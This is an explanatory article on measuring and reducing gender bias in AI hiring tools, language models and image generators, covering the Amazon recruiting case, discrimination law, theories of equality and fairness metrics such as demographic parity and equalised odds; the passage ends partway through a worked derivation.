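# Measuring and mitigating gender bias in AI systems in hiring, language and images

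## What gender bias in an AI system is and how it gets there

Gender bias in an artificial intelligence (AI) system is a systematic difference in how the system treats or portrays people according to their gender, measured against a stated standard. A program that ranks job applicants may place women below men with the same experience. A chatbot may call every nurse "she" and every engineer "he", and an image generator may produce a picture of a man nearly every time a user requests "a surgeon".

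The definition of bias includes a standard because a difference is not a fault in itself. If nine in ten nurses in a country are women, an image generator that draws nine in ten nurses as women matches the workforce but departs from an even split. Whether that is bias depends on which of the two the output should match. Researchers have often not stated the standard they are using. *Language (Technology) is Power* (Blodgett, Barocas and colleagues, 2020) surveyed 146 papers on bias in software that processes human language and found that many never explained which behaviour was harmful, to whom, or why.

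Two kinds of harm recur in this literature. Allocative harm occurs when a system distributes something of value unequally, such as interviews, loans or pay. Representational harm comes from how a system portrays a group, and it can occur even when nobody loses a job or a loan. *Taxonomizing and Measuring Representational Harms* (2023) gives the example of an image search for "doctor" that returns more men than women. Such results can shape what people believe about a group, and so affect the group's standing in society. Evidence of one harm is not evidence of the other, though researchers have often conflated them. Of the papers that Blodgett and colleagues surveyed, 30 gave allocative harm as a motive, but only four proposed a way to measure or reduce it. Some studied stereotypes in language and assumed, without testing, that these would later distort résumé filtering.

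### Unequal treatment and unequal results

Discrimination law distinguishes two ways an employer can disadvantage women, and AI research has adopted the distinction. Disparate treatment means treating someone differently because of gender, as when a recruiter marks down an application because a woman sent it. Disparate impact means that a rule that doesn't mention gender has unequal results. Suppose an employer rejects everyone whose résumé shows a gap of more than a year. If more women than men have stopped work to raise children, the employer will reject more women.

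In the United States, *Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964* covers both ideas. An employer may not refuse to hire a person because of sex, and a claimant need only show that sex was a motivating factor, even if other factors played a part. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the federal agency that enforces the statute, explained in a 2000 letter that disparate impact requires no proof of intent. The claimant has to show that a particular practice causes the unequal result, and the employer can then defend the practice as job-related and consistent with business necessity. The European Union's *Directive 2006/54/EC of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2006) makes much the same distinction between direct and indirect discrimination. A neutral criterion that puts one sex at a particular disadvantage is indirect discrimination unless it serves a legitimate aim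 by appropriate and necessary means.

The two prohibitions can conflict. Title VII forbids altering the results of employment-related tests on the basis of sex, so an employer whose test passes too few women cannot legally correct this by adding points to women's scores.

Disparate impact is also politically disputed. In June 2026 the US Justice Department issued an opinion that the EEOC's guidelines on it are unconstitutional because, in the department's view, they pressed employers into racial discrimination. Title VII itself has not changed, and private plaintiffs and state agencies can still enforce it, according to the National Law Review. The outcome matters for automated hiring because a program can exclude women without anyone intending it. Drawing on her time as EEOC chair, Burrows (2026) argues in *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age* that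 the old test of whether a screening device measures what the job requires remains one of the few tools for holding employers to account.

### The systems

A scoring model turns facts about a person into a number. Its developers collect past examples, each with a set of features (years of experience, words on a résumé) and a label, the recorded outcome the model must predict. Training adjusts the weight on each feature until the predictions fit the labels as closely as possible, so the labels are the model's only standard of merit. The employer then ranks new applicants by score or sets a cut-off.

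An embedding is a list of numbers that a model uses to represent a word, a text or an image. Training gives similar lists to words that appear in similar contexts, so "doctor" ends up near "hospital". The same process puts "nurse" nearer to "she" than to "he" if writers have used "nurse" more often with "she". Some hiring tools rank applicants by how close the embedding of their résumé is to that of the job advertisement.

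A language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, learns from a large body of text to predict what comes next. After the words "The nurse said that", it assigns a probability to "she", "he", "they" and every other possible continuation. The software picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the step. The model's probabilities therefore determine gender when the prompt doesn't specify it.

After a model has learned to predict text, developers use post-training to shape how it behaves. They typically show it examples of good answers, then have people or other models compare pairs of answers, and adjust the model to make the preferred kind more likely. This turns the text predictor into an assistant that follows instructions, and gives developers a chance to discourage stereotypes.

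An image generator learns from pictures paired with text descriptions. *Evaluating and comparing gender bias across four text-to-image models* (2025) describes one generator that learned from 1.1 billion such pairs in its first stage of training. In the common design, called diffusion, developers add random noise to pictures and train the model to remove it. To make a new picture, the model starts from pure noise and removes it step by step, guided by the embedding of the user's prompt. A prompt such as "a CEO" doesn't specify the person's gender, so the model fills it in from the patterns it has learned.

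### How bias gets in, and Amazon's recruiting engine

The best-known case in hiring is a program that Amazon built and then abandoned. Dastin (2018) reported it for Reuters in *Amazon scraps secret AI recruiting tool that showed bias against women*, citing five anonymous people who knew the project. From 2014, a team in Edinburgh built 500 models, each for a specific job function and location, and taught each to recognise some 50,000 terms from past candidates' résumés. The program rated applicants from one to five stars. By 2015, Amazon had realised that the program was not rating candidates for software and other technical jobs in a gender-neutral way.

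Unequal historical data was part of the cause. The models looked for patterns in ten years of résumés sent to the company, most of them from men. The engine marked down résumés containing the word "women's", for instance in the name of a chess club, and gave lower ratings to applicants from two women's colleges. More careful record-keeping would not have fixed this. Suresh and Guttag (2019), in *A Framework for Understanding Unintended Consequences of Machine Learning*, use the term historical bias for harm that arises even from perfectly measured and sampled data, because the world the data describe is unequal. They note that women were 5% of Fortune 500 chief executives in 2018. An image search for chief executives that reproduced that share would be accurate but could still do harm.

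Labels can also carry bias when they record someone's past decision instead of the quality the employer cares about. Suresh and Guttag illustrate this with two hypothetical engineers. One finds that her smile detector misses more women's smiles than men's, so she collects more pictures of women, and the detector improves. The other finds that his model rates too few women as suitable for a job. He also collects more examples of women, but the model doesn't improve, because its labels are ratings that people gave to earlier candidates. If the raters undervalued women, every new example from the same source repeats the error. Dastin did not report which outcome Amazon's models learned to predict, so nobody outside the company can tell how much of the bias came from recruiters' earlier choices and how much from the scarcity of women among the applicants.

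The engine also used proxies, features that reveal gender indirectly. It gave little weight to skills that most technical applicants share, such as the ability to write code, and favoured verbs more common on male engineers' résumés, such as "executed" and "captured". Amazon edited the programs to make them neutral to particular terms, but Dastin's informants said the models might still find other discriminatory ways to sort candidates. Even after "women's" is removed, a model that uses 50,000 terms can recover much of the same information from sports, societies, colleges and turns of phrase, none of which looks suspicious on its own.

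The Amazon case is good evidence of how a model picks up bias from résumés but weak evidence of allocative harm, because little is known about how Amazon used the engine. Dastin's informants said that recruiters looked at its recommendations when searching for new hires but never relied solely on the rankings. Amazon declined to comment on the engine in an early version of the story, carried by Arab News. In the updated Reuters version, it said the tool "was never used by Amazon recruiters to evaluate candidates", but did not elaborate or dispute that recruiters had looked at its recommendations. No published figure shows how large the penalty on women was, or whether any woman lost an interview because of it. Gender bias was also not the only reason the project ended. The engine often recommended unqualified people, with results that were almost random, and Amazon had disbanded the team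 by the start of 2017.

The way people use a tool is also a source of bias. A skewed ranking does far more damage if a recruiter interviews only the top five candidates than if the recruiter treats it as one consideration among several. One of Dastin's informants said the goal was to feed in 100 résumés, get five back and hire those candidates. Suresh and Guttag use the term "deployment bias" for a mismatch between a model's purpose and its actual use. Testing the model alone will miss this bias. According to *ECHO* (2025), a framework for anticipating harm from AI, it often occurs when a system gradually shifts from assisting people to acting without them.

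Bias can also enter today's language models, which came after Amazon's engine, through the choices developers make in post-training. The people who write example answers and choose between drafts bring their own assumptions about what makes a good answer, and a developer may also deliberately push against a stereotype. Developers of image generators face similar choices after the main training. In *Evaluating and comparing gender bias across four text-to-image models*, Meta's generator showed men in 82% of its pictures of surgeons, while OpenAI's showed women in 82%. The comparison did not isolate the cause, but both generators learned from large collections of captioned pictures, and a gap that wide suggests that the developers' decisions contributed to it.

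### Amplification

A system can be more skewed than the data it learned from, which researchers call amplification. Suppose a program learns from 100 staff profiles of receptionists, 70 of women and 30 of men, and then has to guess the gender of receptionists whose profiles give no clue. If it guesses "woman" 70% of the time at random, it will be right in 58% of cases (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3). If it guesses "woman" every time, it will be right in 70%. Training for accuracy alone will therefore produce a program that always guesses "woman", turning data with 70% women into output with 100%.

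*Men Also Like Shopping* (2017) introduced a measure of how much software that labels activities in photographs amplifies gender bias in its training data. For each activity, the measure compares women's share of the people doing it in the training data with their share in the model's predictions. For cooking, the share rose from 0.66 to 0.84, an amplification of 0.18.

This measure can get the direction of a bias wrong when one gender dominates the whole collection. *Directional Bias Amplification* (2021) showed this with a widely used set of photographs in which about 71% of the people are men. Men appear in 56% of the pictures with ovens, and because that is more than half, the 2017 measure treats ovens as linked with men. But 56% is below men's overall share of 71%, so ovens are in fact linked with women. A model trained on these pictures exaggerated that link and predicted men with ovens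 10 percentage points too rarely, which the 2017 measure scored as a reduction in bias. The revised measure corrects for how common each group is overall.

Models do not always amplify the bias in their training data. In controlled experiments, Hall, van der Maaten and colleagues (2022) found in *A Systematic Study of Bias Amplification* that amplification occurs mainly when a person's group is easier to recognise than the thing the model is supposed to predict. Its strength also varied with the model's accuracy, capacity and overconfidence, and with the amount of training data. Removing amplification still leaves a model with all the bias of its training set, according to *Fairness and Bias Mitigation in Computer Vision* (2024).

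Some papers use the word for a different comparison, between a system's output and the actual workforce. In *Newer Is Not Fairer* (2026), four versions of the image generator Stable Diffusion showed women on average 20 to 31 percentage points less often than US employment figures would imply. The training pictures may already have shown too few women, so not all of that gap is necessarily the model's exaggeration. The gap also depends on the choice of reference group. The study set the share of women among cleaners at 46%, an average of janitors and building cleaners (about 29% women) and maids and housekeepers (about 89%). A generator that draws mostly male cleaners is fairly close to the figure for janitors and building cleaners but far from the one for maids and housekeepers.

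Biased text and pictures that AI systems produce may also become training data for later models. The Gender Equity Policy Institute's *How AI Fails Women* (2026) lists this among four mechanisms that recur across AI systems.

### Two categories of gender

Most of the research records gender as either female or male, often because the reference data leave little choice. *Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle* (2026) compares a language model's stories about people at work with official US employment counts, which have only those two categories. *Are All Genders Equal in the Eyes of Algorithms?* (2025) defines gender as fluid and social but analyses only women and men, because its data gave no way to identify trans or intersex people. Gender is even harder to record in generated images, because the person shown usually does not exist and a viewer or classifier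 can only assign a perceived gender from appearance.

Such studies leave out non-binary people and pronouns other than "she" and "he". They either count trans women and men within the two totals without identifying them as trans, or put them in the wrong category. These omissions hide known problems. *Gender Inclusivity Fairness Index (GIFI)* (2025) cites earlier research in which language models were more likely to misgender people who use other pronouns than people who use "she" or "he". Blodgett and colleagues count a system's failure to recognise that a group exists as a representational harm, and a benchmark with two categories cannot detect it. A two-category audit of a hiring tool would also find nothing wrong if the tool passed equal shares of women and men but rejected every applicant who identifies as neither.

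## Deciding what a fair result would be while women and men remain unequal

Women held 27.6% of chief executive posts in the United States in 2019, according to official employment statistics cited in *Bias Preservation in Machine Learning* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2021). The paper adds that jobs commonly associated with women pay less on average. Many women also take career breaks to care for others. *The Neutrality Fallacy* (Weerts, Xenidis and colleagues, 2024) points out that occupational segregation explains part of the pay gap, because women are concentrated in lower-paying sectors such as healthcare and education.

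Inequality between women and men makes it hard to say what a fair AI system would do. A system that matches the world as it is repeats the inequality, but someone has to justify any departure and decide how far it should go.

### One prompt, four possible targets

Suppose women hold 20% of engineering jobs in the user's country, and an image generator given the prompt "an engineer" shows a woman in 30% of its pictures. That share is 10 percentage points too high if the pictures should match the workforce, and 20 points too low if they should show an even split. Somebody first has to choose a target share, the proportion of women and men that the output should show, because counting more pictures won't settle which standard is right.

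Matching the workforce share of 20% women gives an accurate impression of the profession, at least for one country in one year. But most people request only a few pictures, so a generator that meets this target still shows a man to four in five users who ask for one engineer. An even split avoids presenting either gender as the normal engineer, but it misleads anyone who takes the pictures as evidence of who does the job.

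A third option is the share of women there would be without discrimination. Nobody knows that number, and any estimate depends on which causes count as discrimination. Wachter and colleagues cite research in which teachers' biased marking was followed by lower grades for girls in mathematics and made them less likely to study the subject later. An estimate that removed only employers' discrimination might be close to 20%, while one that also removed the effects of schooling and unequal childcare could be much higher. Some fairness methods model such causes explicitly, but their designers still have to decide which effects to remove.

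The last option is to do whatever the user asks. This works for a prompt like "a female engineer", but not for one that doesn't specify a gender. In that case, a designer can sometimes let the user choose. Wang, Phan and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness through Difference Awareness*, give the example of the Turkish sentence "o bir doktor", which doesn't indicate the doctor's gender. A translation program can offer both "she is a doctor" and "he is a doctor". An image generator could likewise return several pictures, but it would still need a default mix of women and men.

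Wang and colleagues reviewed 37 benchmarks, or standard sets of test questions, for fairness in language models. More than half measured associations, such as the jobs a model gives to women and men, without specifying whether the answers should reflect the world as it is or as it should be. *Algorithmic Unfairness through the Lens of EU Non-Discrimination Law* (2023) finds no explicit rule in European Union law for choosing a fairness metric, and the metrics themselves all require something to be equal without settling what that should be.

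The same question applies to shortlists. Suppose 20 women and 80 men apply for an engineering job and a tool picks ten people to interview. If the shortlist mirrors the applicants, it contains two women and eight men, and each group has a selection rate of 10%. If it is evenly split, the selection rate is 25% for women and 6.25% for men, which gives men an impact ratio of 0.25. The share of women there would be without discrimination is again unknown, because discrimination may have affected who trained as an engineer, who applied and how recruiters read the résumés. The user's wishes count for less than they do with pictures, since an employer generally can't lawfully ask for a shortlist of men. Interview places are also limited, so giving one to a woman means a particular man loses out, which doesn't happen when a tool draws a woman.

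### Equal treatment, equal results and equal standing

Formal equality means treating people alike. On this view, the tool should apply the same criteria to all 100 applicants, and the employer should accept however many women are selected. Substantive equality takes account of people's unequal starting positions, because equal treatment alone will carry those differences into the result. Weerts and colleagues give the example of an employer who bases every new salary on the applicant's previous one. This treats everyone alike but carries an existing pay gap into the new job.

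EU law's ban on direct discrimination expresses formal equality, and its ban on indirect discrimination goes part of the way towards substantive equality. Positive action goes further than both, covering measures to redress past disadvantage, from targeted advertising to quotas. The EU's Court of Justice has treated quotas strictly. In the *Kalanke* case, it rejected an automatic preference for a woman over an equally qualified man. In *Marschall*, it accepted a similar preference because the employer could still choose a man for reasons specific to him. In *Abrahamsson*, it struck down a university's policy of hiring a sufficiently qualified woman over a better-qualified man.

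These rulings leave little room for an evenly split shortlist if the women on it have clearly lower scores, but they may allow a tie-break. Weerts and colleagues suggest that an employer could treat two candidates as equally qualified if their scores differ by no more than, say, 0.05, and then prefer the under-represented group. A woman with 0.90 could then go ahead of a man with 0.92, provided that a person reviews each candidate's circumstances and can reverse the preference. In the United States, Title VII's ban on adjusting employment test results by sex would also be an obstacle to any scheme that altered the scores themselves.

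This all assumes that the scores measure merit. If the model learned from recruiters who undervalued women, a woman's 0.90 may represent the same ability as a man's 0.95. Weerts and colleagues argue that correcting such an error avoids discrimination, and that courts shouldn't judge it as positive action. Leaving the scores alone would give men an unfair advantage. The argument is persuasive where there is evidence of the error, but that evidence has to come from outside the scores, for example from how the same people performed on a better measure of the job. A gap between women and men looks the same in the data whether it comes from recruiters' prejudice or from a real difference in training that itself has unjust causes.

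Formal and substantive equality both compare what women and men receive. In "What Is the Point of Equality?" (1999), the philosopher Elizabeth Anderson focused instead on how people relate to one another. She criticized luck egalitarianism, which Arneson (1999), in a reply to her article, describes as the aim of removing the effects of bad luck that people did nothing to bring on themselves. She preferred what she called democratic equality, the view that society should ensure its members can interact as social equals (Pomona College, *Philosophy, Politics, & Economics 160* course notes). Philosophers call views of this kind relational equality.

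For a luck egalitarian, a girl whose teachers steered her away from mathematics has had bad luck, and a shortlist that ignores this leaves it uncorrected. Someone who follows Anderson would instead ask whether the system treats or presents women as inferiors. Representational harm then matters in its own right, and counting women is only part of the test. A generator could show 50 women in 100 pictures and still fail if the men lead the meetings and the women take the notes. However, relational equality does not set a target share of women, so people have to judge what the pictures show as well as count the women in them.

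### Whether the records can be trusted

Some of the disagreement about shortlists concerns facts that nobody can observe directly. In *On the (im)possibility of fairness*, Friedler, Scheidegger and Venkatasubramanian (2016) separate the qualities a decision-maker cares about, which they call the construct space, from the records that stand in for them, which they call the observed space. In hiring, the construct might be an applicant's knowledge of the job, and the observation might be years of experience. The decision, such as who gets an interview, forms a third space.

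They define a fair process as one in which people who are close together in the construct space receive decisions that are close together. The difficulty is that an algorithm has access only to the observed space, so a designer must assume something about how the two are related. Friedler and colleagues describe two such assumptions, which they call worldviews:

- "What you see is what you get" holds that the record reflects the true quality with very little distortion.
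- "We're all equal" holds that women and men, as groups, have essentially the same distribution of the true quality, though individuals differ.

Suppose the women who apply have six years of experience on average and the men have eight. Under the first worldview, the men know more about the job on average, and a tool that favours experience is fair. Under the second, both groups know the same amount, so experience is a faulty measure and the tool should correct for the two-year gap. Friedler and colleagues proved that a designer can guarantee fairness between individuals only under the first worldview, and can guarantee that a system does not discriminate between groups only under the second.

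The choice is hard to test because the true quality usually can't be measured, as *Avoiding Disparity Amplification under Different Worldviews* (2018) notes. Each assumption may also be partly true. Women who took career breaks may have lost some current knowledge, but less than their missing years suggest. *On the Apparent Conflict Between Individual and Group Fairness* (2019) argues that disputes over whether to be fair to individuals or to groups are really about how far each worldview holds. Employers can investigate that question more easily, by checking whether years of experience predict performance equally well for women and men.

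Weerts and colleagues identify a risk in relying only on the assumption that "we're all equal". Equalising selection rates accurately corrects a biased measure only if that bias explains the whole gap between women and men. If part of the gap reflects unequal education or opportunity, equalising rates does more than correct the measure and becomes positive action, perhaps without the employer realising it.

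The worldviews are less helpful for pictures, because even if the employment figure of 20% is accurate, the designer still has to decide whether pictures should match it.

### Metrics that keep a gap and metrics that question it

Wachter and colleagues sort fairness metrics by how they treat inequality already in the data. They imagine a perfect classifier, a model that reproduces every label in its training data. A metric is bias-preserving if this model always satisfies it, and bias-transforming if the model can fail it.

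Suppose that past recruiters marked 40 of 80 men and 5 of 20 women as suitable. A model that copies these decisions makes no errors for either group, so it passes any test that compares women's and men's error rates. But it selects 50% of the men and 25% of the women, an impact ratio of 0.5, so it fails a test that compares selection rates. If the recruiters were prejudiced, only the comparison of selection rates would indicate a problem.

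Wachter and colleagues classed 13 of the 20 fairness metrics in a 2018 review as bias-preserving, including two that qualify only if the model can predict perfectly without using gender. They argue that EU law aims at substantive equality, and that an employer who uses a bias-preserving metric where inequality is well documented may have to justify the resulting disparity in court. But Weerts and colleagues suggest that employers have limited options for correcting the disparity, because courts have treated positive action as an exception to equal treatment, and EU law permits member states to adopt it but does not require them to. An employer could therefore face a legal challenge either for reproducing a gap or for closing it too directly.

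Bias-transforming metrics can also do damage. A bank that gave loans to equal shares of two groups, without regard to their incomes, could push some members of the poorer group into bankruptcy. A milder version compares only people who share some relevant characteristic, such as salary, but a company may choose a characteristic that makes its system look fair. Wachter and colleagues recommend publishing the choice so that others can dispute it. They also acknowledge that their argument assumes existing inequality is a problem. A reader who rejects that premise has no reason to prefer a bias-transforming metric.

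Bias-preserving metrics are hard to apply in hiring because checking error rates requires knowing who was suitable, and an employer doesn't learn how rejected applicants would have performed. To find out, the employer would have to hire some applicants at random.

For the engineer pictures, copying the workforce share preserves the existing gap in much the same way, and an even split transforms it.

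### When equality leaves people worse off

A system can also become more equal by serving the better-off group less well. Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023), in *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning*, call this levelling down when the loss does nothing to help the other group. Their main example is an imaginary cancer-screening program that misses more cases among Black patients than among white patients. Its developers first make the program more cautious with Black patients, so it catches more of their cancers but also raises more false alarms. When they can't improve it further without unacceptable drawbacks, they could close the remaining gap by making the program miss more cancers in white patients, but this would not make any Black patient healthier.

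Standard methods tend to narrow a gap partly by lowering the rate for the group that is ahead, because they look for the most accurate model that satisfies an equality rule. Accuracy falls least when the software changes the decisions about which the model is least certain, and both groups contain some of these. The software therefore turns a few rejections into acceptances in one group and a few acceptances into rejections in the other. Mittelstadt and colleagues ran example code from two widely used fairness toolkits, FairLearn and IBM's AI Fairness 360. Both narrowed the gap between women and men partly by lowering the rate for the group that had been ahead. Developers usually report only the size of the gap, which hides this loss. Reporting each group's rate would reveal it.

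Whether this objection applies to hiring depends on whether places are limited. If there are only ten interview places, a woman can gain one only if somebody else loses it, so raising women's selection rate may require lowering men's. If the tool instead decides who may take an online skills test, and the employer can test everyone, rejecting more men helps no woman. Mittelstadt and colleagues propose setting a minimum rate for every group in place of strict equality. In their demonstration, the disadvantaged group's selection rate rose to match the other group's, which did not fall. The loss of accuracy was larger, because the model had to reverse decisions about which it was more confident.

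Levelling down also shows why relational equality matters in practice. When a court ordered Jackson, Mississippi, to desegregate its public swimming pools, the city closed them all. This left Black and white residents equally without public pools, and the Supreme Court upheld the closure. A metric that compared only access would also have shown no inequality, even though the city had closed the pools rather than let Black and white residents share them.

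### When treating groups alike is the mistake

In some tasks, a system has to recognise a difference between women and men to be correct. The compulsory draft in the United States applies only to men, so a chatbot that describes it as gender-neutral is wrong. Weerts and colleagues note that heart disease can present differently in women, so a diagnostic model may become more accurate if it knows the patient's sex.

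Wang and colleagues call the ability to recognise such cases difference awareness. They found that 32 of the 37 benchmarks they reviewed were based on treating groups alike. They wrote 16,000 multiple-choice questions in eight sets. Half the questions called for distinguishing between groups and half for treating them the same. Four sets had factual answers, such as which group is over-represented in an occupation. The other four depended on values, such as whether more effort should go into bringing a particular group into a job. The distinction matters because a model can get a fact wrong, but people can reasonably reject the values behind the second kind of question.

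They tested ten models in late 2024. The two that scored as fairest on popular older benchmarks, with at least 0.95 out of 1, rarely scored above 0.75 on the new questions. More capable models were better at telling when a distinction was appropriate, but no better at recognising the differences themselves. Telling a model to be unbiased usually made its answers worse. For example, a model that had correctly answered that women were over-represented in an occupation would then answer that neither women nor men were. Instructions to pay more attention to differences led models to draw distinctions where they shouldn't.

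The scores combine gender with race, religion and other characteristics, so they do not show how often the problem affects gender in particular. Multiple-choice answers may also differ from what a model writes in ordinary use, and later models may do better. Even so, the reversed answers show that a general instruction to be fair can make a model's answers less factually accurate. A similar failure was widely publicized in 2024, when Google's image generator produced pictures of racially diverse Nazis.

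The engineer example contains two tasks that are easy to confuse. If a user asks what share of engineers are women, the correct answer is 20%, whatever anyone thinks the share should be. But no fact about the workforce determines whether a picture of an engineer should show a woman or a man.

### Who may decide

Critics can object that the unelected staff of an AI company have no mandate to change society. A target of 50% women applies their view of gender to millions of users, many of whom would disagree or never notice. According to Weerts and colleagues, some EU countries also leave private companies out of their rules on positive action, so a developer or employer there may lack the legal authority to pursue it.

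The usual reply is that copying the data is also a choice. A generator that shows men in 80% of its engineer pictures influences users too, and its designers could have built it differently. Gabriel and Ghazavi (2021) argue in *The Challenge of Value Alignment* that no large-scale technology is neutral, because each makes some outcomes more likely and others less so. Wachter and colleagues apply the same reasoning to hiring, arguing that an algorithm that repeats past decisions is neutral only for someone satisfied with those decisions.

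This reply refutes the claim that designers can avoid the question by following the data, but it doesn't show that they should choose 50%, or that the choice should be theirs. A defender of the workforce share can still argue that the figure comes from outside the company and anyone can check it. This transparency is a real advantage, but a company that published a 50% target and its reasons would gain some of it too.

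Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, starts from the fact that people hold different moral views and will probably continue to. He argues that nobody can derive what AI ought to do from what people already do or believe, since they may be mistaken. He thinks designers should look for fair principles that people with different moral beliefs could endorse on reflection, rather than impose the moral theory they themselves think is true.

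This approach settles part of the dispute over the engineer pictures. Someone who wants 20% women and someone who wants 50% could both accept that the generator should follow an explicit request, that a chatbot should give the true workforce figure, and that the company should disclose its default. They would still disagree about the default itself. Dobbe, Gilbert and Mintz (2021) argue in *Hard Choices in Artificial Intelligence* that mathematics cannot resolve such conflicts, in which the options are comparably important but no common scale measures them. They want developers to set up channels through which the people affected can help set the criteria and object to them later. Gabriel and Ghazavi likewise recommend consulting citizens and those whom a technology affects. But the company usually decides whom to consult and what to do with the answers.

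### How the priorities change with the task

The recurring aims in these arguments are accuracy, equal treatment, correcting past inequality and respecting the user's choice. No single ranking of these aims suits every system.

In hiring, equal treatment matters most, because the law protects each applicant and giving one person a job denies it to another. Accuracy matters only if the model predicts ability to do the job, rather than the choices of prejudiced recruiters. Correction is clearly justified when it repairs a faulty measure, but much more rarely when it means preferring women whose lower scores are accurate. The employer's own preference about gender matters least.

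In factual answers, accuracy takes priority over the other aims. A user who would prefer a different figure should still get the true one. Concern about past inequality may justify explaining why only 20% of engineers are women, but it doesn't justify changing the number.

For open-ended images, the user's choice matters most, since a request for a woman engineer harms nobody. Accuracy matters more when the prompt refers to a real group, such as the engineers on a particular historical project. When the prompt doesn't specify gender, correcting for gender inequality and depicting it accurately are roughly equally important, and the designer has to pick a default.

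The positions still differ most on that default and on how much of society's inequality an employer should have to correct. Supporters of formal equality hold that an employer who judges 20 women and 80 men by the same sound criteria has done enough. Supporters of substantive equality reply that the employer is benefiting from a system that discouraged other women from applying. Better evidence on whether the pictures affect who becomes an engineer could narrow the dispute about them but would not end it, because a person could accept that showing more women encourages girls to study engineering and still deny that an AI company should be the one to do it.

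## Choosing a fairness metric

A fairness metric turns a standard of fair treatment into a number that an auditor can calculate from a system's results. Most metrics for hiring tools compare women and men on how often the tool selects them, how often it makes mistakes about them, or how reliable its selections are for each group. The same tool can do well on one comparison and badly on another.

Suppose 1,000 men and 1,000 women apply for jobs at a company, and 500 of the men and 300 of the women are qualified. The base rate, or share of each group that is qualified, is 50% for men and 30% for women. The company's tool shortlists 80% of the qualified applicants and 10% of the unqualified ones in each group.

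| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Qualified, shortlisted | 400 | 240 |
| Qualified, rejected | 100 | 60 |
| Unqualified, shortlisted | 50 | 70 |
| Unqualified, rejected | 450 | 630 |
| Total shortlisted | 450 | 310 |

### Comparing selection rates

Demographic parity, also called statistical parity, requires the tool to shortlist the same share of each group:

P(shortlisted | woman) = P(shortlisted | man)

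The left side is the probability that the tool shortlists an applicant, given that she is a woman. In the example it is 31%, against 45% for men, so demographic parity fails.

The impact ratio expresses the same gap as a group's selection rate divided by the highest rate of any group, which for women is 0.31 / 0.45 = 0.69. The best-known threshold is the US four-fifths rule, from the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which the EEOC (1978) issued with three other federal agencies. Under the guidelines, the agencies generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact. The tool would have to shortlist 360 women to reach 0.8.

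The four-fifths rule has never been a legal definition of discrimination, though software developers often treat it as one. Raghavan and Kim (2024), in *Limitations of the "Four-Fifths Rule" and Statistical Parity Tests for Measuring Fairness*, explain that the agencies meant it as a rule of thumb for deciding which employers to look at. Courts have found disparate impact with ratios above 0.8 and have declined to find it with ratios below 0.8. The guidelines also contain exceptions. A gap small enough to pass the rule can still count as adverse impact if it is both statistically and practically significant, or if the employer discouraged women from applying. A gap large enough to fail the rule may not count if a recruiting drive aimed at women made the applicant pool unusual.

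The guidelines may not last. The Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel called them unconstitutional in *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), though it noted that they were still in effect. According to the National Law Review, the EEOC's agenda projected that a final rule rescinding much of its part of the guidelines would be issued in November 2026 and take effect in January 2027. Even if the threshold is changed or dropped, the impact ratio would still be a simple way to describe a gap.

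*Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (Hardt, Price and Srebro, 2016) repeats two objections to demographic parity. The first is that a company could pick qualified men carefully, choose women at random and still satisfy the metric, as long as it selected the same percentage of each group. This can happen unintentionally if the training data include few women. The second is that a perfect tool can fail to satisfy it. In the example, a perfect tool would shortlist 500 men and 300 women, for an impact ratio of 0.60, worse than the 0.69 of the tool that makes mistakes.

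### Comparing error rates

Hardt and colleagues proposed comparing only people who are alike in the quality that the tool is meant to predict. Their metric of equal opportunity requires the tool to find qualified women as often as it finds qualified men:

P(shortlisted | qualified, woman) = P(shortlisted | qualified, man)

This probability is the true positive rate. Equalised odds adds a second requirement, that unqualified women and men also have the same chance of getting through:

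P(shortlisted | unqualified, woman) = P(shortlisted | unqualified, man)

This is the false positive rate. The example meets both requirements, with rates of 80% and 10%. The difference in selection rates comes entirely from the difference in base rates.

A tool that predicts perfectly always satisfies equalised odds, so a company can meet this standard by improving its predictions. Hardt and colleagues argue that equalised odds also places the burden of poor prediction on the company. If a tool finds 80% of qualified men but only 60% of qualified women, the company must either gather better information about women or accept lower accuracy for men.

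### Comparing how reliable a selection is

A recruiter who receives the shortlist doesn't know who is qualified, and may want to know how far to trust it. Predictive parity requires the same share of the shortlisted women and men to be qualified:

P(qualified | shortlisted, woman) = P(qualified | shortlisted, man)

The tool's precision, the share of selected candidates who are qualified, is 400 / 450 = 89% for men and 240 / 310 = 77% for women, so the tool fails predictive parity even though it satisfies equalised odds.

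Calibration applies the same idea to scores. For every score s, women and men who receive it should be equally likely to be qualified:

P(qualified | score s, woman) = P(qualified | score s, man)

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, use a stricter version of calibration in which the share of qualified people at each score must also equal that score, so that 70% of the people who score 0.7 are qualified. They point out that without calibration, a recruiter has a reason to treat a woman and a man with the same score differently.

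A calibrated score can still fail predictive parity once the employer sets a cut-off. Suppose the employer shortlists everyone who scores at least 0.6. If most of the shortlisted men score 0.9 and most of the shortlisted women score 0.6, a larger share of the shortlisted men will be qualified, even though men and women with the same score are equally likely to be qualified.

### Why the metrics conflict

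The conflict became widely known through COMPAS, a program used in US courts to estimate the risk that a defendant will reoffend. In 2016, ProPublica reported that among defendants who did not reoffend, the program had rated Black defendants high-risk nearly twice as often as white ones. Its developer replied that a high-risk rating was equally reliable for both groups. *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) showed that both claims could be true. Because the recorded reoffending rate was higher for Black defendants (51%) than for white defendants (39%), a rating that was equally reliable for both groups led to unequal error rates.

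Her result takes a few lines to derive. Write p for a group's base rate, TPR and FPR for its true and false positive rates, and PPV for precision. In a group of N applicants, the tool correctly shortlists TPR × p × N people and wrongly shortlists FPR × (1 − p) × N. Dividing the second number by the first gives the number of unqualified people on the shortlist for each qualified one. Precision determines the same ratio, so

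FPR × (1 − p) / (TPR × p) = (1 − PPV) / PPV

and therefore

FPR = p / (1 − p) × (1 − PPV) / PPV × TPR

The identity holds for the example:

- Men: 0.5/0.5 × 50/400 × 0.8 = 0.10
- Women: 0.3/0.7 × 70/240 × 0.8 = 0.10

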